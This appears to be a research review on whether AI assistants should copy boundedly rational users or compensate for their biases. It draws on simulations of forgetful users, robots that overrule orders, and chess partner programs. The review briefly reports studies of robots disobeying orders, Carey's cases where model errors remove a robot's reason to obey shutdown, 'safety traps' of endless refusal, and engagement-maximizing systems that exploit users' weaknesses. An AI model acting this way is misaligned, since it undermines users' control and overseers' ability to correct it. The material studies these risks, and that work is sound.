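The first inequality holds because extra programs cannot lower the maximum, and the second because no program is harder for the assistant to run than for the user. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) come close to this argument in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, where they favour bounded optimality as the aim for artificial agents. An assistant that copies a user with fewer resources will usually fall short of that standard.

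The signal-reading example shows how much can be lost by copying. Suppose the user wants the quieter of two hotels, and the signals are reviews that each name one as quieter. With the earlier numbers, each review is right 70% of the time and reading it takes 0.03 points off her score, so she does best by reading three. If reading a review takes only 0.0018 points off the score when the assistant does it, the assistant's best plan is to read 25.

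| Reader | Reviews read | Chance of the quieter hotel | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 3 | 78% | 0.694 |
| Assistant that copies her | 3 | 78% | 0.779 |
| Assistant that uses its own abilities | 25 | 98% | 0.938 |

Reading three reviews was a good plan for the user only because reading took her so much effort. Finding the assistant's best program may be intractable, but the assistant can always use the user's program until it has a better one.

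The second premise fails more easily. If the assistant has the wrong goal, its extra ability works against the user. The environment can also change when other people know who is making the decision. Suppose a stranger must offer the user a share of £100, and both get nothing if she refuses. He knows that she refuses anything below £40 out of pride, so he offers £40. If she hands the decision to an assistant, and he knows that it accepts any amount that leaves her richer, he offers £1. The assistant could refuse the same offers she would, but this helps only if the stranger believes that it will. She can solve the problem by publicly setting a minimum of £40, without having the assistant copy her other habits.

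### When an assistant mistakes a bias for a value

An assistant that mistakes a user's bias for something the user values will pursue the bias, and a more capable assistant will pursue it more effectively. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong make this argument in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) and illustrate it with a simulated video service. Armstrong had earlier proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals.

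Each day the service picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user. Five numbers describe features she might enjoy, such as the genre and the characters, and five describe tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers for her tastes and her weaknesses. If Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ<sub>p</sub> the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, she watches to the end with probability

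$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

The right tricks can therefore make up for a video's poor match with her tastes, but she benefits only from the match. Her reward is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², and a reward of zero equals what she would get from doing something else.

When a system knows all ten of the user's numbers and picks the video she is most likely to finish, she finishes it about 77% of the time, and her average reward is about −2.4. When a system picks the video closest to her tastes, she finishes it only 46% of the time, but her average reward is about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the zero point of the reward scale, so the negative sign means little, but the gap of more than five points does not depend on that choice.

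The difference between the two systems' objectives matters more than what information they have. The first system does harm because it maximises the number of finished videos. Gorman and Armstrong nevertheless conclude that giving an AI information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values. A compensating assistant carries this risk too, because it needs a model of the user's weaknesses, which anyone who changed its objective could use to exploit her.

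This argument is weaker against strict imitation than it seems, because strict imitation copies a bias only at its usual strength. The woman who keeps forgetting that the bakery is closed on Mondays would walk there then with or without an imitating assistant. But an assistant that mistakenly inferred that she loves the walk might send her every day.

### Biases that people disown

People often reject their own biases once they notice them. If an assistant should serve the standards its user accepts on reflection, it should not copy biases she would reject. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue along these lines that developers should align AI to people's aspirations. For example, people say they want accurate answers but reward answers that agree with them, and they watch videos late into the night and then wish they had slept.

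It is hard to find out what someone would disown. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine a hiring manager who says that a range of educational backgrounds matters, but whose choices strongly favour elite universities. The choices may reflect a prejudice the manager would be glad to lose, or the manager may sincerely think graduates of those universities are better and say otherwise because it sounds respectable. The paper suggests showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. It adds that people may not know at first how they want to decide.

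Kazeev and Phan would judge an assistant by how well its results serve the user's own goal. They warn that an assistant optimized only for patients' health would learn to exaggerate, because patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint that good results cannot override. This is a sensible limit on compensating for a user's biases, since a user who would disown her bias might also object to an assistant that lied to correct it.

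### When the error is the assistant's

One argument for copying the user is that she may have a preference or a piece of knowledge that the assistant has missed. Her choice would then look like an error, and the assistant would make a confident mistake by "correcting" it.

A famous pair of gambles, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires

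$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1)+0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

and the second requires exactly the opposite. No utility function for money fits both choices, so an assistant that maximised expected utility would have to overrule one of them.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss another reading, on which people can reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome. They distinguish caution as a strategy for getting other things, such as money, from valuing security for its own sake. If a person values security for its own sake, an assistant that takes risks for her deprives her of something even if the risks turn out well. They report that welfare economists tend to respect people's actual attitudes to risk, largely because they worry about paternalism.

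The hotel example shows how sure of the goal an assistant has to be. Suppose there is a probability *g* that it has misunderstood and is looking for the livelier hotel. It then picks the wrong one 98% of the time, so its overall chance of pleasing the user is

$$0.983\,(1-g)+0.017\,g$$

This falls below her own 78% when *g* exceeds about 21%. When *g* is lower, the assistant does better by relying on its own reading, even though it is sometimes confidently wrong.

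But the assistant could ask whether she wants a quiet hotel or a lively one, which takes her less effort than reading a review. The argument supports copying only when the assistant has good reason to doubt that it knows the goal and cannot find out by asking or in some other way. It also assumes that the user has made this kind of choice before. If she hasn't, there is nothing to copy, and the assistant has to guess at her goals anyway.

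### Rules that work

Human shortcuts sometimes do as well as elaborate methods, which suggests that an assistant could benefit from copying them. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose research on AI systems that model, and possibly replicate, human biases. One of their examples is a spam filter that uses two biases from human reasoning. It beat leading alternatives when it was trained on only a small, unbalanced set of emails.

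Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report similar successes for tallying, a rule that counts the reasons for and against an option without weighing them. When data are scarce, estimated weights can reflect noise rather than a real pattern, and tallying avoids this by estimating none. Another rule, take-the-best, uses only the most important feature on which two options differ. Suppose four yes-or-no features of a flat deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A flat with the first feature is better overall than one without it, whatever their other features, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. Take-the-best then gives the same answer as adding up all the weights.

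Simple rules can also help against opponents, as the poacher's extra weight on captures did against a ranger who was learning.

These are reasons to use a good rule, whether or not the user follows it. If the weights were 5, 4, 3 and 2, a flat that won only on the first feature would score 5 against the other flat's 9. An assistant that knew the weights could drop take-the-best at once, while a person might keep using it out of habit. The poacher's rule likewise gave no clear advantage against a ranger who did not learn. An experienced user's habits are still a good source of rules, because practice may have taught her something about her surroundings that the assistant doesn't know.

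### Behaviour that others can predict and check

People can plan around an assistant only if they know roughly what it will do. Since they know their own habits well, they should find it easy to predict an assistant that shares those habits, check its work and take over from it. Keswani and colleagues make a related argument that many people want AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that can faithfully explain its reasoning. Such an assistant is closer to following reasoning the user endorses than to imitating the user, because it need not repeat what the user does when tired or rushed.

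The argument for copying the user is strongest when the user and the assistant share the work. Suppose a machine can solve a Rubik's cube in 20 moves, but a person must take over after the tenth. The machine's solution doesn't help her if the cube is then in a state that her own method would never produce. If the machine used her slower method, she would know how to finish. If she only wants a solved cube, the shorter solution is better.

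Familiar methods are less useful for checking. If the hotel user checks the assistant by reading three of the 25 reviews it used, the majority of her three will disagree with its answer about 21% of the time, and the assistant will be right in 96% of those cases. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will choose the quieter hotel 78% of the time, the same as without the assistant. She would do better to ask for the count, say 18 reviews to 7, and read a few reviews to see whether the assistant reported them correctly, which makes its work easy to check without making it less accurate.

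People may not be able to predict even their own behaviour in an area they know little about. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an inexperienced investor who picks her own shares will probably get less predictable results than an expert.

### Acting in someone's name

Some assistants write emails, negotiate and make promises for a user, and other people treat these actions as hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues call such an assistant a proxy, in contrast to an off-the-shelf tool. In their account, lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients in this way, while doctors and travel agents don't. If a proxy should represent its user faithfully, and faithful representation means acting as she would, then it should copy her. An assistant much bolder than its user would give her colleagues a false idea of her and might commit her to things she would never have agreed to.

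Others base the argument on autonomy. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an influential account that defines paternalism as interfering with a person's capacity to set and pursue her own ends, without her consent, because one believes it will benefit her. An assistant that silently replaced a user's choices with better ones could fit that definition.

Human agents act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's right of control, according to the American legal summary that Desai and Riedl (2026) quote in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. This differs from copying the principal, since a client can control a lawyer without wanting the lawyer to argue as badly as the client would. Desai and Riedl also want alignment research to adopt human agents' duties of loyalty, which it currently lacks. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) goes further and describes an assistant that would act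 in the user's best interests and refuse some requests, such as requests for advice on self-harm.

The argument from delegation applies to a user's goals, her commitments and the impression others form of her, but not to her slips. Reading 25 reviews for a user who asked for the quieter hotel isn't paternalistic either, because she set the goal and consented to the help.

One practical advantage of copying is that the user can more easily notice when the assistant stops serving her interests. An assistant that may depart from her choices for her own good can also do so to benefit its provider, and she may not notice the difference. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) warns that biased data or the provider's sources of revenue can steer financial advice away from the client's interests. If an assistant that was supposed to copy her began to trade three times as often as she ever had,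 she could see that it was no longer copying her.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither a user's choices nor the preferences behind them are the right target for a general assistant. They criticise a group of four claims that they call preferentism:

- People act so as to satisfy their preferences, at least approximately, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
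- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should meet this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

The third claim matters most for a personal assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to it on several grounds. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons. Two users may both prefer the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is cheap. An assistant that has learned only the ranking cannot predict which of them would still want the hotel if its price doubled.

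Preferences can also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. A utility function must still rank one above the other or assign them equal value. An assistant that relied on such a function might push the person towards an option they did not prefer.

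Finally, preferences change. When someone learns new facts, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But people's preferences also change when they take up an art and come to love it, or when they get used to having few options. The new preferences may then be no better informed than the old ones, so the assistant cannot use that standard to choose between them. An assistant can also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if assistants are judged only by whether they satisfy preferences, nobody can distinguish one that respects its users from one that has taught them to want what it provides.

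Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. For a general assistant, they propose standards that fit its role. A good assistant would stay aware that it may misunderstand the user, and it would respect other people. It would help the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and would sometimes put her values before her immediate request. They argue that everyone with a stake should help negotiate these standards.

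Kazeev and Phan agree that preferences are the wrong target but distrust the negotiation, because people with harmful values would take part in it. They want a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. The two proposals differ most over what society should allow. For an ordinary personal decision, both leave the final trade-off to the user, and an assistant still has to learn what she prefers. Under this critique, her preferences are therefore evidence about what would serve her, but they do not settle it.

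Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource-rational models partly because these give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. An assistant using such a model would treat a choice the user made in a hurry as weaker evidence of her values than one she had considered for a week.

### A cautious saver

Suppose a woman ten years from retirement has £10,000 in a deposit account. She has never owned stocks, and she asks an assistant to manage the money until she retires. *InvestAlign* (2025) gives its simulated investors a deposit that pays 4% a year and stocks that return 7% on average, with a volatility (how much returns vary from year to year) of 17%. The results below use these figures and assume that yearly returns are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, which is a common assumption in finance. The mixed portfolio is rebalanced every year to half deposit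 and half stocks, and all results are before tax, fees and inflation.

| Investment | Average after ten years | Median after ten years | Chance of ending below £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | £14,800 | £14,800 | 0% |
| Half deposit, half stocks | £17,100 | £16,500 | 2% |
| Stocks | £19,700 | £17,400 | 13% |

An assistant that imitates its user leaves the money in the deposit account, as she would have done. Copying her gets harder when new kinds of investment come up. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries 13 times and write instructions for an AI agent. The participants then made another 13 similar choices. An agent given a person's earlier choices matched 74% of the later ones, and an agent given only the written instructions matched 71%. People who more often chose in the pattern Allais described were harder to predict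 from either source. Ellis and Huang defined success as matching the person, so their experiment cannot show whether either agent would have served anyone better by choosing differently.

**Compensation.** The assistant has to work out why she avoids stocks. A standard formula gives the best share of stocks for someone who cares only about her wealth and regularly adjusts her holdings:

$$\text{share in stocks}\approx\frac{0.07-0.04}{\gamma\times 0.17^2}\approx\frac{1.04}{\gamma}$$

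Here γ measures her aversion to risk. The optimal share of her money to put in stocks is about half when γ is 2 and about a tenth when γ is 10. It is above zero for every finite γ, so ordinary caution about wealth cannot explain why she owns no stocks.

A cognitive limit may explain why she keeps her savings in a deposit. If she looks only one year ahead, she sees a 36% chance that stocks will lose money, whereas over ten years the chance is 13%. Or she may never have made the effort to compare stocks with the deposit. In either case, an assistant that compensates for such limits would buy some stocks. But if she needs the money next year for a new roof, or hates having her savings at risk, it should leave the deposit alone. If it bought stocks without finding out her reason and the market rose, she would be richer but might still have lost the security she wanted.

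Her attitude to risk is hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote laboratory estimates that centre on 0.3 to 0.5. With those values, a cautious saver following the formula would put everything in stocks and borrow to buy more. Automated investment services usually use a questionnaire to assign clients a risk label. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some questions had no effect on the label, and that services that gave a client the same label could recommend substantially different portfolios. Language models are also sensitive to such labels. In an example from *AlphaAgents* (2025), the same agent recommended selling a company's shares when told the investor was risk-averse and buying them when told the investor was risk-neutral.

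**Endorsed reasoning.** The assistant shows her the table, asks when she will need the money, and helps her decide how much risk she wants to take. She might accept a 2% chance of loss for a better retirement and choose the mixed portfolio. Or she might say that the risk would make her lie awake worrying, and stay with the deposit. The assistant would then act as an imitating one would, but it would also know what to do if her bank offered an equally safe account at a higher rate.

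Her answer may depend on how the assistant presents the risk. The 36% chance of a loss in one year and the 13% chance over ten years describe the same stocks. The assistant should give her both figures, because mentioning only one could steer her without saying anything false. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes that an AI adviser should gently point out biases that anyone might have, state any disagreement openly, and leave the decision to the user.

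Suppose she chooses the mixed portfolio, stocks fall by a third in the second year, and she tells the assistant to sell. The decision she made when calm now conflicts with the one she made when frightened. The assistant can remind her what she first decided and why, and tell her it thinks selling is a mistake. It should still sell, but it can wait a week first if she agreed at the start to that delay for such orders.

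## Simulations: assistants paired with limited users

The cautious saver's assistant has to guess her goals, but researchers who simulate a user choose the user's goals and cognitive limits themselves. They can then compare assistants that copy the user, obey the user or compensate for the user's limits. However, a simulated user behaves only as its designers think a person would.

### A user who forgets

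Zhu and colleagues, who used the example of the mislaid phone, tested their model of forgetting in a small maze shaped like a T. The simulated user starts in a hallway. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and each of the two arms at the top ends in an object too. The user has to reach the arm whose object matches the one in the room, and it can see only the squares next to it. The wrong arm earns nothing. The right arm earns

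$$1-0.9\times\frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{steps allowed}}$$

so a quick success is worth more than a slow one.

A single number, θ, describes the user's memory. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate user for each of eleven values of θ from 0 to 1, so each learned to cope with its own rate of forgetting.

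| θ | What the user learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks at the object once and goes straight to the right arm |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Looks, forgets before the turn, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and picks an arm at random |

The two users in the middle behave differently because extra looks help one of them much more than the other. Suppose a user's last sighting has to survive two rounds of forgetting. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives with probability 0.6² = 36%, and at least one of five sightings in a row survives with probability 62%. At θ = 0.7, these figures are only 9% and 12%, so it makes more sense for this user to go back after forgetting. For the user with no memory, a trip to the room would only waste time.

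The assistant has to use the user's movements to infer θ and what the user currently remembers. It does this with nested particle filtering, which keeps a large set of weighted guesses.

1. The assistant spreads its guesses evenly over the possible values of θ. For each value, it keeps a further set of guesses about what the user remembers.
2. When the user sees something new, the assistant adds it to every guessed memory. It then makes each memory forget at the rate that belongs to its value of θ.
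3. For each guessed memory, the assistant works out what the user would believe about the object. It then calculates how likely a user with that belief and that θ would be to make the move the user actually made.
4. It multiplies the weight of each guess by this probability and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A value of θ gains weight if the memories attached to it predicted the move well.

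Suppose the assistant considers only θ = 0 and θ = 0.7 and gives them equal weight. The user has seen the ball, has gone through two rounds of forgetting, and now turns back towards the room. Assume that a user who remembers the ball would turn back 2% of the time, and a user who has forgotten it 80% of the time. If θ is 0, the user must remember, so the move had a probability of 2%. If θ is 0.7, the user has forgotten with probability 91%, so the move had a probability of 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.02 = 73%. The weight on θ = 0.7 rises from 50% to 97%. The assistant is also almost certain that the user has forgotten the ball, which it needs to know before deciding whether to offer a reminder.

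An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of memories, and there are soon too many sequences to handle. With weighted guesses, the work per update grows only in proportion to the number of steps so far.

The assistant watched each user for 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze. Its final error averaged 0.0087, compared with 0.27 for always guessing 0.5. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips, and 90% of the initial error had disappeared by step 45. For a user whose θ was 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because the two values lead to similar movements. The estimates took longer and were less accurate for users who moved very randomly.

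Inferring θ would be much harder with real users. In the simulations, the true θ was always one of the eleven values on the assistant's list, and the assistant was given the maze's layout, the way forgetting worked and the user's goal. If a user had liked the left arm for its own sake, the assistant would have had to attribute the user's visits there to bad memory.

In a further experiment, the assistant could help the user. It had information about which arm was correct, and at each step it could do nothing, remind the user of an earlier observation, or recommend a move. Zhu and colleagues set a small score penalty for reminders and a larger one for recommendations. The assistant used reinforcement learning to choose which kind of help to give, while fixed rules determined the content.

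The assistant learned to leave users with good memories (θ up to 0.3) almost entirely alone. Moderately forgetful users got many more reminders, usually just before the turn, and some recommendations. When θ was 0.9 or more, the assistant relied more on recommending where to go, because the user would probably forget a reminder at once. It gave the user with no memory a single recommendation, on the last step. That user can then finish sooner than one with perfect memory, because it never visits the room. An assistant that copied this user would have chosen an arm at random and been wrong half the time.

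The researchers also decided how simulated users respond to help. These users believe every reminder but follow a recommendation only when they are unsure what to do. The man with the mislaid phone might feel so sure about the car that he ignores advice and doubts a reminder about the bookshelf. The published results describe only which hints the assistant gave. They do not compare users' scores with what they would have scored alone or with an assistant that treated everyone the same.

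### A robot that can refuse an order

An assistant that acts for its user has to decide what to do when an order looks like a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this with a simulated person and robot, years before assistants built on language models were common. The person knows their own preferences and usually gives good orders but sometimes slips, as in the Boltzmann model. One robot follows every order. Another infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever is best according to its estimate. The second robot's autonomy advantage is

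$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action})-R(\text{person's order})\big]$$

where *R* is the value to the person.

Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. The inferring robot can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two robots do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake.

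Suppose a coffee machine has two buttons. The user always wants the same drink but sometimes presses the wrong button. An obedient machine makes whatever she orders, while an inferring machine makes the drink she has ordered most often so far, including today's order. The table shows how often the inferring machine makes the right drink.

| Orders so far | User who presses the right button 80% of the time | User who presses it 60% of the time |
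|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The obedient machine stays at 80% for the more careful user and 60% for the more erratic one. After five orders, the inferring machine has improved on this by 14 percentage points for the careful user but only 8 for the erratic user, because each of her orders reveals less about what she wants. After 101 orders, she has gained more, 38 points compared with 20. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the person chose among ten options with ten features each.

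These gains depend on the robot's model of the person. A wrong β did not change the ranking of curry and soup, and the coffee machine goes with the majority whether its model assumes the user errs 20% or 40% of the time. Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for any robot that adopts the preferences that best fit the orders. The result does not hold for a robot that also factors in its prior expectations about those preferences.

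Leaving out something the person cares about is much worse. Suppose an assistant thinks that its user chooses hotels only by price and distance from the station. One hotel costs £60 and is three kilometres away, another costs £90 and is two kilometres away, and the third costs £120 and is one kilometre away. The most expensive hotel is best if being a kilometre closer is worth more than £30 to her, and the cheapest is best if it is worth less. She asks for the middle one because it is quiet. No weighting of price and distance makes that hotel the single best choice, so the assistant treats her request as a mistake and books another.

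In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Giving an assistant too many possible reasons for a choice is therefore safer than giving it too few.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to detect a missing feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only information about the person. If its model is complete, the answer should nearly always be yes, because some set of preferences will usually make a single order look best. If the answer is often no, as it would be for the quiet hotel, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features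 were missing, and just as well when they were not.

Later work found other ways inference can go wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in a robot's model of what people value remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified.

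A robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she could not properly assess a cheaper one. If a robot assumes she compared the two, it will infer that she values flashy packaging. At worst, this kind of error leads the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants. Cognitive limits make such errors likely, because an option a person never noticed looks the same in the record as one she rejected.

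Even a correct model does not protect every user. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out 25% sure that the person wants A. Someone who wants A has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants B might start with either block, so half of them would place it at the side too. After seeing a side block, the robot's confidence in A is

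$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times 0.5}=0.40$$

The robot still rates B as more likely, so it puts the next block on top and spoils A. The person would also have spoiled A by putting their own block on top. Whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below a third, nothing the person does will get them A.

The robot's behaviour is still sensible on average, because it satisfies the 75% of people who want B. A robot that took every side block as a request for A would satisfy the 25% who want A and half of the rest, or 62.5%. The proof by Milli and colleagues also concerns an average over the preferences the robot expects to meet, so a user with unusual goals may be better off with a robot that simply obeys.

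Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot treat the person's moves as deliberate signals. If people who want B always begin with the top block, anyone who begins with a side block must want A, and everyone gets the right shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for a class of tasks like this one. The method works perfectly only if people choose their moves with the robot's interpretation in mind, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it leaves people more control even when people don't choose that way.

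An assistant that overrides orders to keep its user safe may also keep preventing harm without ever achieving the user's goal. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, calls these situations "safety traps". A robotic wheelchair would be in one if it refused every slightly risky route.

Most of this work uses tiny tasks, but in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plans, of which there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the player placed or broke only 158. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

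Laidlaw and colleagues trained the simulated player partly by having it imitate people. But an assistant trained by imitation helped much less than the one that inferred the player's goal, both in simulation and with real people. Imitation was useful for predicting what the player would do next, which the assistant needed to know to do something different and complementary.

### Chess with a weaker partner

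The coffee machine can correct a slip by making a different drink. In other tasks, the user does part of the work and the assistant has to continue from the result. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) studies this situation in chess, where programs have long been stronger than any human. Hamade and colleagues paired a strong program with Maia, a weaker one trained to predict human players' moves, including their mistakes. They mainly used a version that imitates fairly weak amateurs, with a rating of about 1100.

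Two chess teams, each with a strong and a weak player, compete in one of two formats. In the tag-team format, one partner is picked at random before every turn to make the move, and partners cannot confer. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The program that plays best alone may be a poor partner because it plans as if it will make all the later moves itself. Suppose a sharp attack gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the strong player makes the next move, but only 40% if the weak one does. A quieter move gives 75% and 65%. The program chooses the attack because it compares only 90% with 75%. If each partner is equally likely to move next, though, the attack gives an average chance of 65% and the quieter move 70%.

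Hamade and colleagues built three programs that take the partner into account. The first averages over the moves the weak players are likely to make and, in the tag-team format, over who will move next. The second searches through future positions using Maia's predictions of players' moves. The third is a version of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, trained further in team games with Maia. Each program teamed with a Maia against the ordinary Leela and another Maia. The table gives the share of points each program won, with a draw counting as half a point.

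| Strong player | Alone against Leela | Tag team | Hand and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over likely moves | 14% | 66.5% | 56.5% |
| Searches with Maia's judgement | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60% |
| Leela retrained in team games | 12.5% | 55% | 55% |
| Maia | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

The first three programs lost heavily to Leela alone, yet each was a better partner than Leela in both formats. The last row tests imitation directly by replacing the strong player with a copy of the weak one. That team won very few points, so being weaker than Leela was not enough to make a program a good partner.

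Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the averaging program lost 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The partner's improvement of about 0.8 points was larger than the program's own loss of about 0.2 points.

Only part of that difference came from helping the partner. The averaging program also set traps for the opposing Maia, which lost an extra 1.38 points on the next move. In hand and brain, the program that searched with Maia's judgement had the best score, although its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than a free choice would have. It seems to have gained by provoking more mistakes from the other team. Only the averaging program improved its partner's moves overall, by 0.3 points.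 A higher team score is therefore weak evidence that a program is good for its partner. The results also support Gorman and Armstrong's warning that a model of someone's weaknesses can be used to exploit that person.

The programs kept some of their advantage over Leela with partners they weren't designed for. Those designed for a Maia that imitates players rated 1900 were still better partners than Leela for the 1100 version, but those designed for the 1100 version were not always better than Leela for the 1900 one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that programs designed for the weaker Maia play bad moves to set traps, which fail when a better player sees through them. In these games, overestimating a weak partner was safer than underestimating a strong one. Programs designed for a generic Maia also generally beat Leela when playing with models of two particular people, though by less than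 with the partner they were designed for. They had no such advantage with radically different partners.

The study included no human players, so its relevance to people depends on how closely Maia's play resembles theirs. Shoresh and Loewenstein, in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), note that Maia predicts more than half of human moves correctly, although a player typically has over 30 to choose from. They checked whether it still plays like a person in a team, where a stronger partner may lead it into positions that amateurs seldom reach. It kept most of the human habits they looked for, such as favoring captures and checks, but did not show people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

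A program can also reproduce a weak player's moves without having a weak player's limits. *Playing Dumb* (2026) investigates whether a chess model that imitates players of different strengths still contains, at its weaker settings, knowledge that would support better moves. If it does, it might respond to a hint differently from a person who lacks that knowledge. Newer models of human play may be better stand-ins for real players. *Chessformer* (2026) describes how research has moved from a separate model for each skill level to a single model for all levels, and then to predicting individual players' moves.

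### What simulated users leave out

All three sets of simulations support using knowledge of a user's limits without copying them. The chess study gives the clearest evidence, because it included a partner that played exactly like the weak player. In the maze and obedience simulations, the assistant did better by treating the user's errors as clues to what the user remembered or wanted.

But the researchers mostly tested each assistant on the kind of user it was built for. In the maze, the assistant explained the user's behaviour with the same forgetting process that had generated it. When Milli and colleagues removed a feature from the robot's model, or Hamade and colleagues changed the weak partner, the advantage shrank or disappeared. A simulation can show only what happens under the errors its designers included, so tests with people are essential. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via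 Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports one such test, in which a program that adapted to its partner's skill raised joint scores by 22% to 47% over an earlier method.

A simulation also measures only what its designers include in the score. The simulated maze user gains nothing from finding the way unaided, though a real user might prefer to look for the ball without help. Annoyance at being interrupted is included only as a penalty that the researchers chose.

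Real users may also change their behaviour once they have help, and computational rationality predicts that they will. Suppose a maze user with perfect memory has 20 steps. Visiting the room and then taking the right arm uses 10 steps and earns 0.55. Going straight to an arm uses 6 steps and earns 0.73 if it is the right one, or 0.365 on average for a random guess. Alone, the user should visit the room. With an assistant that always gives directions at the turn, the user should skip the room. The assistant would then observe a user who behaves as if they had no memory. If the assistant failed, the user would have to guess. Zhu and colleagues trained their users to navigate without an assistant and kept each user's memory fixed, so their simulation could not produce this effect.

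## Trials and surveys: how people respond to human-like assistants

Several research teams have paired people with AI agents, mostly in games, and others have asked people what kind of assistant they would want.

### Cooking with a partner

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both earn the same points for every soup.

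In a shared task like this, a partner's mistakes lower the agent's score. Suppose one plan earns 8 points if the partner does her part and 1 if she doesn't, while a safer plan always earns 5. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself expects her to do her part, so it picks the first plan. If she does her part half the time, that plan averages only 4.5 points. In a competitive game, the same misjudgement would do less harm, because an opponent's mistakes leave the agent better off than it expected.

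Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens and trained a program to imitate them. They then trained an agent to earn as many points as possible with this imitator as its partner. Sixty people each played with either this agent or one of two agents that had practised only with other AI agents. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

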